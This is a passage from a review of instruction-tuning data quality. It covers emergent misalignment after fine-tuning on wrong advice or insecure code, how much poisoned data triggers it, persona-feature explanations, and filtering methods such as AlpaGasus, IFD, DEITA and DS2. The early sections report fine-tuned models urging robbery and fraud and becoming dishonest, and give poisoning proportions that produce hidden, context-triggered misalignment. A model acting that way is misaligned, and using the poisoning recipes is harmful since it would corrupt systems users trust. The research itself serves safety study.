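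### Wrong advice about health, law and cars

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether ordinary bad advice has the same effect. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and mathematics. It also wrote separate sets of correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers for each subject. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor, while the subtly wrong ones contained more technical detail.

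The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set and asked each resulting model 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of wrong answers produced misalignment, and the correct sets did not. The model trained on wrong car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked how to make money quickly.

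Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. The scoring may explain part of this, because the researchers treated absurd answers as incoherent, and models trained on obvious errors gave more of those. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark study, assumes the opposite. It lists 41 datasets that reportedly cause misalignment and uses thirteen of them in its experiments. Where a dataset came in several degrees of severity, its researchers chose the most overt version as the most likely to cause misalignment.

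Rewarding wrong answers can also misalign a model, even when none are supplied as training text. Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded inaccurate responses, and it became misaligned.

### How much of the data has to be wrong

Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect responses in datasets of 6,000 examples to find out how much wrong data the effect requires. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but only when 75% of the code responses were incorrect. These were the lowest shares at which their test detected the effect, among the few mixtures they tried. At 5%, the model gave no misaligned answers, but an internal feature associated with misalignment was already more active.

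Those thresholds also depend on the format of the test questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and helpful chat responses. On the usual questions, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When asked to answer inside a Python string, which resembles the training data, it gave misaligned answers 22% of the time with 20% insecure code. Some misalignment remained with 5% insecure code.

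In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary test questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip.

Experiments with other mixtures have also not found a safe proportion of wrong advice. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that adding unrelated chat data to bad financial, medical or sports advice reduced misalignment only slightly. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), four models became more dishonest after training on cleaned Alpaca data mixed with very small amounts of harmful medical advice. Dishonesty is a broader outcome than the malice Wang and colleagues measured, so it may appear with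 less harmful advice in the mixture.

The effect of insecure code seemed easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues retrained the misaligned GPT-4o on secure code for 35 steps of four examples (120 examples by their count), and misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Retraining it on correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5%, although that model still wrote insecure code more often than the model retrained on secure code.

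Later work makes this recovery look less complete. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. The model recovered within 40 examples, and further training on risky advice did not misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model a second time. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT models trained on insecure code could still give misaligned answers to code-like prompts after training on 10,000 helpful chat examples.

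Susceptibility also varies between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with over 200 billion parameters. It usually appeared after the model had learned the task, so stopping training early avoided most of it. But smaller size does not reliably protect a model. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters and produced misalignment in all of them by training them on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice.

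### GPT-4o trained on 10% to 90% wrong answers

*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* measured accuracy on the training subject as well as misalignment outside it. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples about code, finance, health or law, with 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the answers wrong. A model judge then rated the fine-tuned model's answers to about 100 new questions on the same subject. The table shows how many answers the judge rated poor or dangerous when the errors in the training data were obvious.

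| Subject | Untuned | 10% wrong | 25% wrong | 50% wrong | 75% wrong | 90% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 29 | 49 |
| Finance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 57 | 84 |
| Health | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 55 | 75 |
| Law | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 41 | 90 |

The researchers describe these results in contradictory ways. In the results section, they call the effect of 10% to 25% wrong data insignificant. In the abstract, they write that such data dramatically degrades performance within the subject but not moral alignment, and in the conclusion that both performance and safety drop dramatically. The table supports the results section. Models tuned on 10% or 25% wrong answers gave at most one more or one fewer bad response than the untuned model. Subtle errors at those rates produced at most one bad response per run, although a judge might miss some subtle errors.

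The number of answers rated excellent did fall sharply. With 10% obvious errors, it dropped from 89 to 16 in finance, from 92 to 42 in health and from 78 to 9 in law, though most of the other answers were still good. The drop hardly depended on the error rate. In finance, 14 answers were rated excellent with 25% errors and 17 with 50%. The study has no model fine-tuned only on correct answers, so the drop could come from fine-tuning on these responses rather than from the errors in them. The experiment is therefore not good evidence that a small share of errors does more damage than frequency matching predicts.

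The finance and law models gave no harmful answers to unrelated questions when half or less of the training data was wrong. When 90% was wrong, between 22.5% and 46.5% of their answers were harmful. The code models gave no harmful answers at any error rate. The published health figures are an exact copy of the finance figures, so they cannot be used to check Wang and colleagues' 25% threshold for health. The study looked only at the most probable answer to each question, so it could have missed rarer misbehaviour.

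### The persona explanation

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, many of which correspond to a recognizable concept. They found the features that became more active after training on wrong answers, then strengthened or weakened them directly. The most influential was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary web text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several other influential features respond to sarcasm.

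One proposed explanation is that a model learns many personas during pretraining, including malicious and sarcastic ones. Fine-tuning on wrong advice would then strengthen any persona that makes such advice more likely, because this lowers the loss. The same persona also affects answers about money or politics, so the model's behaviour changes there too.

As a rough picture, suppose training works like inferring whether a reckless or a careful author wrote the answers. The reckless author is wrong 90% of the time and the careful one 5%. Each wrong answer multiplies the odds of the reckless author by 18, and each correct answer divides them by 9.5. The evidence favours the reckless author once more than about 44% of the answers are wrong. An ordinary slip is much weaker evidence, because careful authors make them too. If the reckless author makes a certain arithmetic mistake in 10% of answers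 and the careful one in 5%, seeing it only doubles the odds. Real training adjusts many features gradually, so the 44% figure is not a prediction of when a model's behaviour would change.

Evidence from open models supports the idea that the relevant personas exist before fine-tuning. When Vetter and colleagues strengthened one feature in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on good advice, up to 62% of its answers were misaligned. After training on bad advice, at most 35% were. Only about a fifth of the features they selected had such an effect, but randomly chosen features almost never did.

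Nadaf looked for a persona in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning. He had the model process the same responses twice, after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as cautious, and recorded the difference in its internal activity. Removing the directions corresponding to this difference throughout training on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the untuned model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

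The removal also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, which may be why the broader misalignment did not appear. When Nadaf removed the same directions from a model that was already misaligned, only about a third of the misalignment disappeared, so something else may help sustain the rest.

Nadaf contrasts the persona account, in which the model infers an author's character, with one in which the broad change is a by-product of training updates that make the model worse at one task and happen to affect others. If the persona account is right, the same amount of bad data should have more effect when it covers several subjects. Spreading the data over four subjects increased the probability of misaligned answers slightly more than a mechanical combination of four separately trained models did. But the rate at which a judge scored answers as misaligned did not reliably exceed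 the average for one subject.

Another of his results fits the persona account poorly. In his training runs, insecure code with an educational explanation produced at least as many misaligned answers as the same code without one (4.5% to 8.0%, against 1.8% to 5.2%), so the apparent intent of the training data made no clear difference to behaviour in those runs. Rao and colleagues also found that abrupt changes in a model's adapter weights, which earlier work had linked to emergent misalignment, did not consistently coincide with changes in its behaviour. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers another explanation, that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep personas distinct. The steering experiments are strong evidence that personas play some role, but they don't establish that strengthening a bad persona is the whole mechanism.

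### Whether accidental errors have the same effect

In most of these experiments, researchers told language models to write the wrong answers. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on human data with natural faults: 6,000 vulnerable functions from public code, 5,039 poor answers to mathematics questions, and 1,876 questions and answers with problems such as a missing graph or prohibited content. The fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers within 5 to 10 training steps, but they also gave incoherent ones. When the researchers excluded versions of the model that were too incoherent, less than 1% of answers were misaligned for every dataset.

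Models trained on the faulty human datasets were only slightly more misaligned than models trained on sound ones, and not consistently. The faulty datasets also did not strongly activate the toxic persona feature. A model trained on ordinary Python functions advised one user to deter a neighbour by urinating on the lawn each morning, which is odd but much less malicious than what models produced after training on deliberately wrong answers. When GPT-4o lightly reworded four of the human datasets, models trained on them became less incoherent and less misaligned, which suggests that writing unfamiliar to the model caused part of the problem.

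Vetter and colleagues tested human text differently. They collected web pages that strongly activated harmful persona features, many about villains and domination, and turned them into instruction examples with the original content intact. Models trained on these examples gave misaligned answers at most 4.6% of the time, and the model that reached this rate was incoherent 32% of the time. When a GPT model wrote new examples based on the same pages, training on those produced up to 10.4% misaligned answers with less than 10% incoherence. The pages were not mistaken answers to questions, so the experiment is better evidence about human writing than about accidental error.

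Human data may be a poor guide to current instruction datasets, since language models now write many of the responses. A model's accidental errors share its style but lack the consistent bad intent of the experimental data, and this difference probably matters. In *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a language model rated how coherent and deliberate the faults in a dataset looked, as opposed to scattered noise. A forecast based mainly on the highest such rating did substantially better than chance at predicting which behaviours would get worse. However, most of the datasets contained faults that the researchers had put there.

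Their closest test of ordinary data used UltraChat, a large set of model-written conversations. Removing the examples their method flagged usually made models choose fewer misaligned options in multiple-choice questions, but had no clear benefit in open-ended conversations. Scattered accidental errors are therefore unlikely to cause the strong effect seen with deliberately bad advice. A consistent fault, such as a teacher model regularly telling people to ignore medical symptoms, is a more plausible risk. Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that a developer would need to test for such a fault with prompts that resemble the faulty examples.

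## When small curated instruction sets match large ones

A developer worried about errors in a large instruction dataset can instead train on a small set of carefully chosen examples. In 2023, people tended to prefer responses from a model trained on 1,000 such examples to responses from the same base model trained on Alpaca's 52,000. Alpaca's errors could explain that result, but the chosen examples were also less repetitive, more uniform in style and much longer, and any of these differences could explain it too.

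### The LIMA experiment

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves in a uniform tone, and added 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions.

Crowd workers rated the model's responses to 300 test prompts as equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human preferences, in 65% of comparisons, and those of GPT-4 in 43%. The researchers wrote 230 of the test prompts. They report significant contact between the people who wrote these and the people who wrote the training prompts, which may have favoured their model.

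Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people. In support, they added 30 multi-turn conversations to the training set, almost certainly too few to teach the model many new facts, and the share of excellent replies in test conversations rose from 45.2% to 76.1%.

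The hypothesis does not imply that the responses are accurate. In one conversation in the paper, the model trained on the original 1,000 examples outputs the false claim that Buzz Aldrin stepped onto the Moon before Neil Armstrong.

### Fewer errors

To test the effect of data quality, Zhou and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers and another on 2,000 unfiltered ones. ChatGPT rated the models' helpfulness from 1 to 6, and the model trained on filtered data scored about 0.5 points higher. The filters removed answers with few votes, but they also removed short answers and answers in the first person, so the test cannot separate the effect of errors from the effects of length and style.

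Weber-Genzel and colleagues' small T5 experiment isolates errors better, and there correcting the faulty examples hardly changed the score.

In *Less is More*, Paraskevopoulou, Passali and Tsoumakas (2026) found a clearer benefit in an experiment on scientific summaries. They started with 100,000 biomedical articles and used their abstracts as the target summaries. Some abstracts are faulty summaries because they make claims the article does not support. The researchers ranked the abstracts with AlignScore, an automatic measure of how well a source supports a summary, and trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the highest-ranked ones.

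They then scored the model's own summaries of 500 other articles with several metrics. FineSurE uses a language model to check each sentence for factual errors, and G-Eval averages a language model's ratings of consistency, coherence and relevance.

| Training data | AlignScore | FineSurE | G-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 random | 0.825 | 0.913 | 0.843 |
| 5,000 selected | 0.883 | 0.957 | 0.849 |
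| 10,000 random | 0.833 | 0.917 | 0.848 |
| 10,000 selected | 0.866 | 0.947 | 0.868 |
| All 100,000 | 0.828 | 0.935 | 0.874 |

The gain in AlignScore is partly circular, since AlignScore was also used to select the training data. The gain in FineSurE is better evidence that training on well-supported targets makes a model more accurate. The selected abstracts may also be closer to the article's wording, in which case the model may simply have learned to copy more. Training on the full pool still gave the best G-Eval score, but its lead over training on the 10,000 selected examples is very small.

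### Less redundancy

A random sample has, on average, the same error rate, style and response length as the dataset it comes from. If a model trained on the sample does as well as one trained on the full dataset, the rest of the data was redundant, and the other three explanations are unnecessary.

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, compared training on small random samples with training on the full dataset. They used OpenHermes, which has over 1 million examples, most of them written by models, and the English part of WildChat, which has about 440,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT. They drew five samples of 10,000 examples from each dataset and trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on every sample. On benchmarks that need no model judge, these samples, 1% to 2% of the data, gave on average 70% to 89% of the improvement that the full dataset gave.

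Redundancy therefore explains much of why small sets do well. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that training their 7-billion-parameter model on up to 16 times as many filtered Stack Exchange answers did not raise the ratings a judge gave its responses.

A small set can also waste examples if many of them are similar. Zhou and colleagues got better ratings by training on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers than on 2,000 wikiHow articles, whose prompts are all "how to" questions, although they acknowledge that the two sources differ in other ways. Xia and colleagues used a single source, OpenHermes. They first selected the examples that were hardest for the model to predict, and then the hardest ones within each cluster of similar examples.

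Selecting with clusters raised Qwen2's average from 54.0% to 57.2%. The whole gain came from the mathematics test GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 55.0% to 81.1%. Every other score fell slightly. The first selection favoured long responses and may have left out most of the short worked solutions.

### More consistent style

Zhou and colleagues say only that preliminary experiments favoured a consistent format. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) come closest to testing this in *Long Is More for Alignment*. They took the 1,000 longest responses in Alpaca and had GPT-3.5 Turbo criticize each one, then write a better version with the same content. A Llama 2 7B model trained on the originals won 3.2% of its AlpacaEval 2 comparisons with a GPT-4 model, and one trained on the rewritten versions won 6.0%. The second model's responses were slightly shorter, so length does not explain the gain.

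The instructions to GPT-3.5 also covered accuracy and level of detail, so it may have corrected errors or added information. When one model rewrites every response, the responses become better organized as well as more alike. The experiment is therefore good evidence that presentation matters, but it doesn't show that consistency matters in itself.

### Longer responses

Zhao and colleagues also trained models on the 1,000 longest Alpaca responses without rewriting them, a selection that ignores quality. GPT-3.5 gave most of these examples 3.5 out of 5, well below the 4.5 that AlpaGasus, a method that keeps the examples a model rates highest, requires. Yet GPT-4 preferred the resulting Llama 2 7B model to one trained on LIMA's examples in 46.3% of comparisons and the LIMA version in 28.3%.

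The researchers checked whether the judges' preference came from a bias toward length. They prevented the models trained on the full Alpaca dataset and on AlpaGasus examples from stopping before 150 tokens, which made their responses about as long as those of the model trained on the longest examples. The judges still preferred the latter model. But forcing a model to continue can produce padding, so this comparison may be unfair to the other two models.

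Other checks are more convincing. Raising the limit on response length made their best Llama 2 7B model's responses over a third longer without raising its win rate. In 71% of 425 judgments, people told to ignore length preferred the model trained on the longest examples to the one trained on all of Alpaca.

Xia and colleagues trained models on long examples selected from each cluster and tested them on benchmarks that don't use a judge. Llama 3 averaged 56.2% with examples from OpenHermes and 55.5% with examples from WildChat, compared with 53.0% and 53.4% for random samples. Qwen2 gained nothing on OpenHermes and did slightly worse on WildChat. Long responses can therefore teach a weaker base model something useful, and their advantage isn't only due to judges' bias toward length.

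### Skills that small sets do not teach

The subject of the fine-tuning examples affects what a model learns, which suggests that fine-tuning teaches more than style. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) tests this directly by comparing a model fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples with one fine-tuned on 1,000 GSM8K solutions. The second model was far more accurate on GSM8K, but GPT-4o preferred the first model's responses to the same problems, though many were wrong. As with the imitation models that copied ChatGPT's style, a high win rate can make a small general set look sufficient when the model has not learned the skill.

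Xia and colleagues' results for OpenHermes also vary by skill. The table gives scores in percent, with the range over the five random samples. IFEval tests whether a response follows instructions that a program can check.

| Test | Llama 3, untuned | 10,000 random | All data | Qwen2, untuned | 10,000 random | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 55.1 | 53.9–59.7 | 73.2 | 72.4 | 81.7–83.5 | 80.1 |
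| HumanEval (code) | 37.6 | 42.1–49.0 | 46.4 | 55.7 | 59.3–64.3 | 63.3 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 60.9 | 60.8–64.7 | 63.3 | 59.1 | 59.7–61.9 | 61.4 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 65.3 | 62.7–63.8 | 63.9 | 70.2 | 67.9–68.9 | 68.5 |
| IFEval | 19.4 | 39.2–44.6 | 46.4 | 28.8 | 33.3–38.1 | 40.9 |

Llama 3 gained 18 points in mathematics from the full dataset and very little from the samples. Qwen2 was already much better at mathematics, and the samples were enough to bring out what it could do. The full dataset also beat every sample on IFEval, though by only a few points. (The paper gives Llama 3 identical IFEval scores after training on all of OpenHermes and all of WildChat, so one of them may be a copying error.)

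More data improves a skill only if the data includes examples of that skill. After training on all 440,000 WildChat conversations, Llama 3 solved only 56.9% of the GSM8K math problems.

A model can learn mathematics from a small instruction set if the set concentrates on that subject. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, selected examples from a pool of 5.8 million by how closely a model's internal representation of each one resembled its representation of sample test questions. Llama 2 7B scored 33.9% on GSM8K after training on 10,000 examples chosen this way, compared with at most 21.8% after training on 326,000 random examples.

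Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, compared a selected 10% of two datasets with the full versions, using Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. A model judge preferred the models trained on the smaller sets. Their wins exceeded their losses by 17% to 31% of the prompts. On Alpaca-GPT4, a dataset built like Alpaca, the selected 10% also gave higher GSM8K scores than the full set. On WizardLM, which has harder, multi-step instructions, the full set gave higher GSM8K scores, with 55.4% against 52.8% for Llama and 32.4% against 29.4% for Mistral. It also beat the 10% chosen by each of four other selection methods.

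The full WizardLM set also gave Llama a higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, 14.8% against 13.1% for the smaller set, so response length may explain part of the judge's preference for the smaller set. Han and Huang's comparison shows that much of each dataset was unnecessary or harmful for most tests. It doesn't show how much careful selection contributed, because they do not report results for a random 10% of the data.

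A model tuned on 1,000 to 10,000 general examples can come close to one tuned on many more if the examples cover the main kinds of request and the pretrained model already has the skills being tested. A set this small is least likely to be enough for multi-step mathematics on a weaker base model, or for following several exact constraints at once.

### Choosing from millions of examples

General-purpose models usually need many skills, and their developers start with far more data than Alpaca contains. Choosing good examples at that scale is difficult. Xia and colleagues tried six selection methods that don't rely on a stronger model, and none was significantly better than random selection. Their statistical test probably had little power, because it pooled scores from benchmarks of very different difficulty. But most of the methods' averages fell within or below the range of five random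 selections.

In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) also found that selection methods often fail to beat random samples, and that running them can cost more than training on the full dataset. When Ivison and colleagues selected 326,000 examples for seven tests together, four of six methods did worse than a random sample balanced across sources. Selection by similarity to sample test questions did best. It matched training on the full pool when it used about 6% of the data, and beat it when it used more than 1 million examples. Because this method selects examples for relevance, its success is little evidence of how much harm errors cause.

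Open models have continued to use large instruction sets. The set described in *Tulu 3* (2024) has 939,000 examples. To build it, the developers identified the skills on which an earlier version of the model lagged, collected or generated data for each, found the best mixture for each skill separately, and then combined the mixtures. DeepSeek's later set of R1 outputs was nearly as large.

Ivison and colleagues compared the official Tulu 3 set with other selections of the same size from the data its developers had considered. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 73.3% on the seven tests when trained on the official set, 76.1% when trained on examples similar to the sample test questions, and between 74% and 75% when trained on random examples. The random examples came from datasets the Tulu developers had already chosen, which gave them an advantage over a sample of the open web.

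## Filtering instruction data with model scores

Reviewing 52,000 examples by hand is expensive, so many developers have a language model score each example and train only on those that score well. Some ask a model to rate the response, and others use the probabilities that a model assigns to its tokens. Researchers usually judge such a filter by the quality of the model trained on the examples it keeps. This doesn't show whether the filter identified the incorrect responses, because filtering may also have changed the length, style or subjects of the data.

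### Ratings from a model judge

In *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT rated the accuracy of each response in the Alpaca instruction data from 0 to 5, in steps of 0.5. The researchers kept the 9,229 examples rated 4.5 or higher and fine-tuned LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on them. In GPT-4's evaluations, these models outperformed ones trained on all 52,002 examples and ones trained on 9,000 random examples. Human raters compared the 13-billion-parameter model with its full-data counterpart on 160 prompts. They preferred the model trained on filtered data on 63 prompts and the full-data model on 33, with 64 ties.

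Benchmark scores changed much less. Compared with the full-data model, the larger filtered model gained at most 0.6 points on three tests and lost 1.8 on MMLU. On all four tests, it scored 0.3 to 1.1 points higher than the model trained on random examples.

A looser threshold, a minimum rating of 4, removed 13,000 examples and kept about 39,000. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on them beat the full-data model on two of four sets of test prompts and had no advantage on the other two. Most of the gain from the stricter threshold therefore came from removing another 30,000 responses, all of which ChatGPT had rated 4 out of 5 for accuracy. Unless ChatGPT missed many errors, most of those responses were probably not wrong, and the gain must have come partly from something other than accuracy. Chen and colleagues evaluated the filter by the performance of the resulting models and did not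 measure how many known errors it caught.

### Comparing the loss with and without the instruction

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, scored examples without an outside judge. Their Instruction-Following Difficulty (IFD) measures how much an instruction $Q$ helps a model predict the response $A$:

$$\text{IFD}(Q,A) = \frac{s(A \mid Q)}{s(A)}, \qquad s(A \mid Q) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log P_\theta(a_t \mid Q, a_{<t})$$

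Here $s(A \mid Q)$ is the average loss over the response's $N$ tokens, and $s(A)$ is the same average when the model sees no instruction. Suppose the response "The mean is 6.8" has a loss of 2.0 without an instruction. Its score then depends on the instruction it comes with:

| Instruction | Loss with the instruction | IFD | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful: "Calculate the mean of 3, 4, 6, 10 and 11." | 0.5 | 0.25 | Ranks it low, so probably drops it |
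| Useless: "Write a sentence." | 1.9 | 0.95 | Ranks it high, so probably keeps it |
| Mismatched: "Name the capital of Australia." | 2.4 | 1.20 | Drops it, because the score is above 1 |

Li and colleagues first train the model for one epoch on 1,000 examples, ten from each of 100 clusters of similar instructions, so that it can follow basic requests. They then score every example in the dataset by dividing the model's loss on the answer with the instruction by its loss without the instruction. They discard examples that score above 1 and keep the highest-scoring 5% or 10%. They reason that a high score below 1 indicates a demanding instruction, from which the model has more to learn. But a vague instruction or a wrong answer can also produce a high score. If the mean of a list of numbers is 6.8, "The mean is 6.4" should be harder to predict from the list than the correct answer, so it should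 score higher and the filter is more likely to keep it.

A LLaMA model trained on the top 5% of Alpaca won 49 of 100 human comparisons with the model trained on the full dataset and lost 26. The result for the top 10% of WizardLM was close to even, with 37 wins and 31 losses. MMLU accuracy fell by about 5 points for both, while accuracy on ARC, a set of science questions, rose by 11 points for Alpaca and barely changed for WizardLM. None of these comparisons used data with known errors.

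Selecting the examples with the highest loss, without dividing by $s(A)$, produced a much worse model than training on the full dataset. A high loss can mean that the answer is wrong or that the question is hard. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.01 to "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, and also to "Hubbard" as the county where Benedict is. Both tokens have a loss of 4.6, but only "Hubbard" is correct. Removing high-loss examples would therefore discard the obscure fact along with the error, while selecting them for their difficulty would include both.

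A low probability for the given answer is stronger evidence of an error when the model strongly favors one alternative. The model may give Canberra a probability of 0.9 when the given answer is Sydney, but spread its probability over dozens of counties for Benedict. The area under the margin uses this difference, yet it did no better than chance at detecting the natural errors in Super-NaturalInstructions. A model can also give a high probability to a wrong answer.

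### Combining quality, complexity and diversity

In *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) built DEITA, a method that scores instruction complexity and response quality separately. They took 2,000 Alpaca examples and had ChatGPT make each instruction more complex five times in succession. ChatGPT then scored all six versions of each instruction in a single prompt, because it gave most examples similar scores when it rated them one at a time. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to predict these scores for new instructions.

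The quality scorer came from the same procedure, except that ChatGPT revised the response five times to make it more helpful, relevant, detailed or creative. The procedure doesn't deliberately introduce errors, so the scorer learns to distinguish plain answers from elaborate ones more directly than true answers from false ones. DEITA ranks examples by the two scores, then goes down the list and skips any example too similar to one already chosen.

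To test each score separately, the researchers used it to select 6,000 examples and fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on them. They did this with two pools of data. The first held about 300,000 examples from the training data of strong open models. The second held 100,000 from Alpaca, Dolly and two other datasets, and had more low-quality examples. GPT-4 rated the trained models out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations.

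| Examples selected by | Cleaner pool | Noisier pool |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Highest perplexity | 4.06 | 1.89 |
| Highest IFD | 5.91 | 2.46 |
| Longest response | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| ChatGPT's accuracy rating (from a sample of 50,000) | 5.61 | 4.44 |
| DEITA quality (from a sample of 50,000) | 5.85 | 5.29 |
| DEITA quality | 6.19 | 5.67 |
| DEITA complexity | 6.27 | 5.57 |

Selecting examples by IFD worked about as well as random choice on the cleaner pool but far worse on the noisier one, as would be expected if defective examples can also score high. High-perplexity examples typically had very short responses. ChatGPT's accuracy rating, the score used in AlpaGasus, did worse than random choice on both pools, perhaps because so many examples tied near the top.

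In the table, choosing the longest responses from the noisier pool scored within 0.02 points of choosing by DEITA's quality score. GPT-4 tends to favour long responses when judging, so this result isn't evidence that the quality score removes mistakes. The same limitation applies to the full method's main results, in which a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 6,000 selected examples, scored 7.22 on MT-Bench and matched or beat open models trained on more than ten times as many.

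### Correcting the judge's ratings

A model's rating can be wrong. *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems* (Pang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user asks which part of Donald Trump's body a gunshot injured in 2024. GPT-4 gave 5 out of 5 to a response saying that nobody has shot him. A human rater gave it 1, because the correct answer is his ear.

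Their method, DS2, estimates how often a judge confuses one rating with another. Let $y$ be an example's true quality from 0 to 5 and $\tilde y$ the judge's rating. A table $T$ holds the confusion rates:

$$T_{ij} = P(\tilde y = j \mid y = i)$$

The true qualities are unknown, so DS2 infers $T$ from similar examples. It converts each example into a vector that represents its meaning, and assumes that an example and its two nearest neighbours have the same true quality. Under this assumption, any difference between their three ratings is due to the judge's errors. The frequency of each combination of three ratings gives enough equations to solve for $T$ and for the share of examples at each true quality.

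The next step decides how many ratings to change. Of the $N_i$ examples rated $i$, the estimated number of mistakes is

$$\tilde N_i = N_i\left(1 - \frac{P(\tilde y = i \mid y = i)\,P(y = i)}{P(\tilde y = i)}\right)$$

Suppose 10,000 examples, 20% of the dataset, have a rating of 5. If 15% of the dataset truly deserves a 5, and the judge gives a 5 to 80% of those examples, then 0.8 × 0.15 / 0.20 = 60% of the 5s are correct and 4,000 are wrong. DS2 changes the 4,000 of these ratings that agree least with their neighbours' ratings. It then selects the examples with the highest corrected ratings, breaking ties in favour of unusual examples.

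Pang and colleagues applied DS2 to 300,000 examples from five datasets. Most of GPT-4o-mini's estimated errors were between adjacent ratings, while small Llama and Mistral judges made more errors. Models trained on 10,000 selected examples outperformed models trained on the whole pool. Human raters confirmed some of the misratings that DS2 found, but the main evidence for the method is again the performance of the final models.

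The assumption about neighbours is weakest for factual errors. "The mean is 6.8" and "The mean is 6.4" have almost the same vector, but only one is right. If the judge correctly gives the wrong one a low rating, DS2 may raise that rating to match its neighbours. The researchers acknowledge that small wording differences can break the assumption, but argue that their ratings also cover rarity and informativeness, and that the estimate of $T$ averages over the whole dataset. Averaging limits the effect of these cases on $T$, but DS2 may still replace a correct individual rating with a wrong one.

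### Repairing examples instead of removing them

Liu and colleagues at Huawei objected that filtering makes a dataset less varied, and built CoachLM to revise weak examples instead. They trained it on about 2,300 Alpaca examples paired with experts' revisions, then had it revise the entire dataset. The share of high-quality examples rose from 17.7% to 78.9%. AlpaGasus kept 17.7% of the dataset, so the measure of quality is presumably the same, a ChatGPT rating of at least 4.5.

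Putting only the experts' revisions back into the Alpaca dataset raised the trained model's win rates by an average of 8.4%, while using CoachLM's revisions raised them by 29.9%. These win rates don't measure how many false statements CoachLM corrected. The experts had added depth or explanation far more often than they had fixed facts or arithmetic, so CoachLM was trained more on expanding responses than on checking them. It can also correct a false statement only if it has learned the right fact.

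Other methods combine removal and repair. *Automated Data Curation for Robust Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) improves the dataset without changing the training procedure. Its pipeline, CLEAR, filters or corrects an example when a language model is confident enough in the change. *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025) uses DS2's corrected ratings and has a language model rebuild the weak examples. RobustFT (2024) is among the methods that detect and relabel wrong responses one at a time, typically with an additional model or some clean reference data (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, *REALM*, 2026).

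A developer can also keep a response and ignore part of it. *Token Cleaning* (2025) treats individual tokens as clean or noisy and trains only on the clean ones. With $m_t = 1$ for a token to learn from and $m_t = 0$ for one to skip, the loss becomes

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In principle, this method suits a long solution with one multiplication error, because discarding the whole example would also remove thousands of correct tokens. However, the method aims to remove uninformative tokens, and it may rate a wrong digit as highly informative if the model gave that digit a low probability.

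### Learning which annotators to trust

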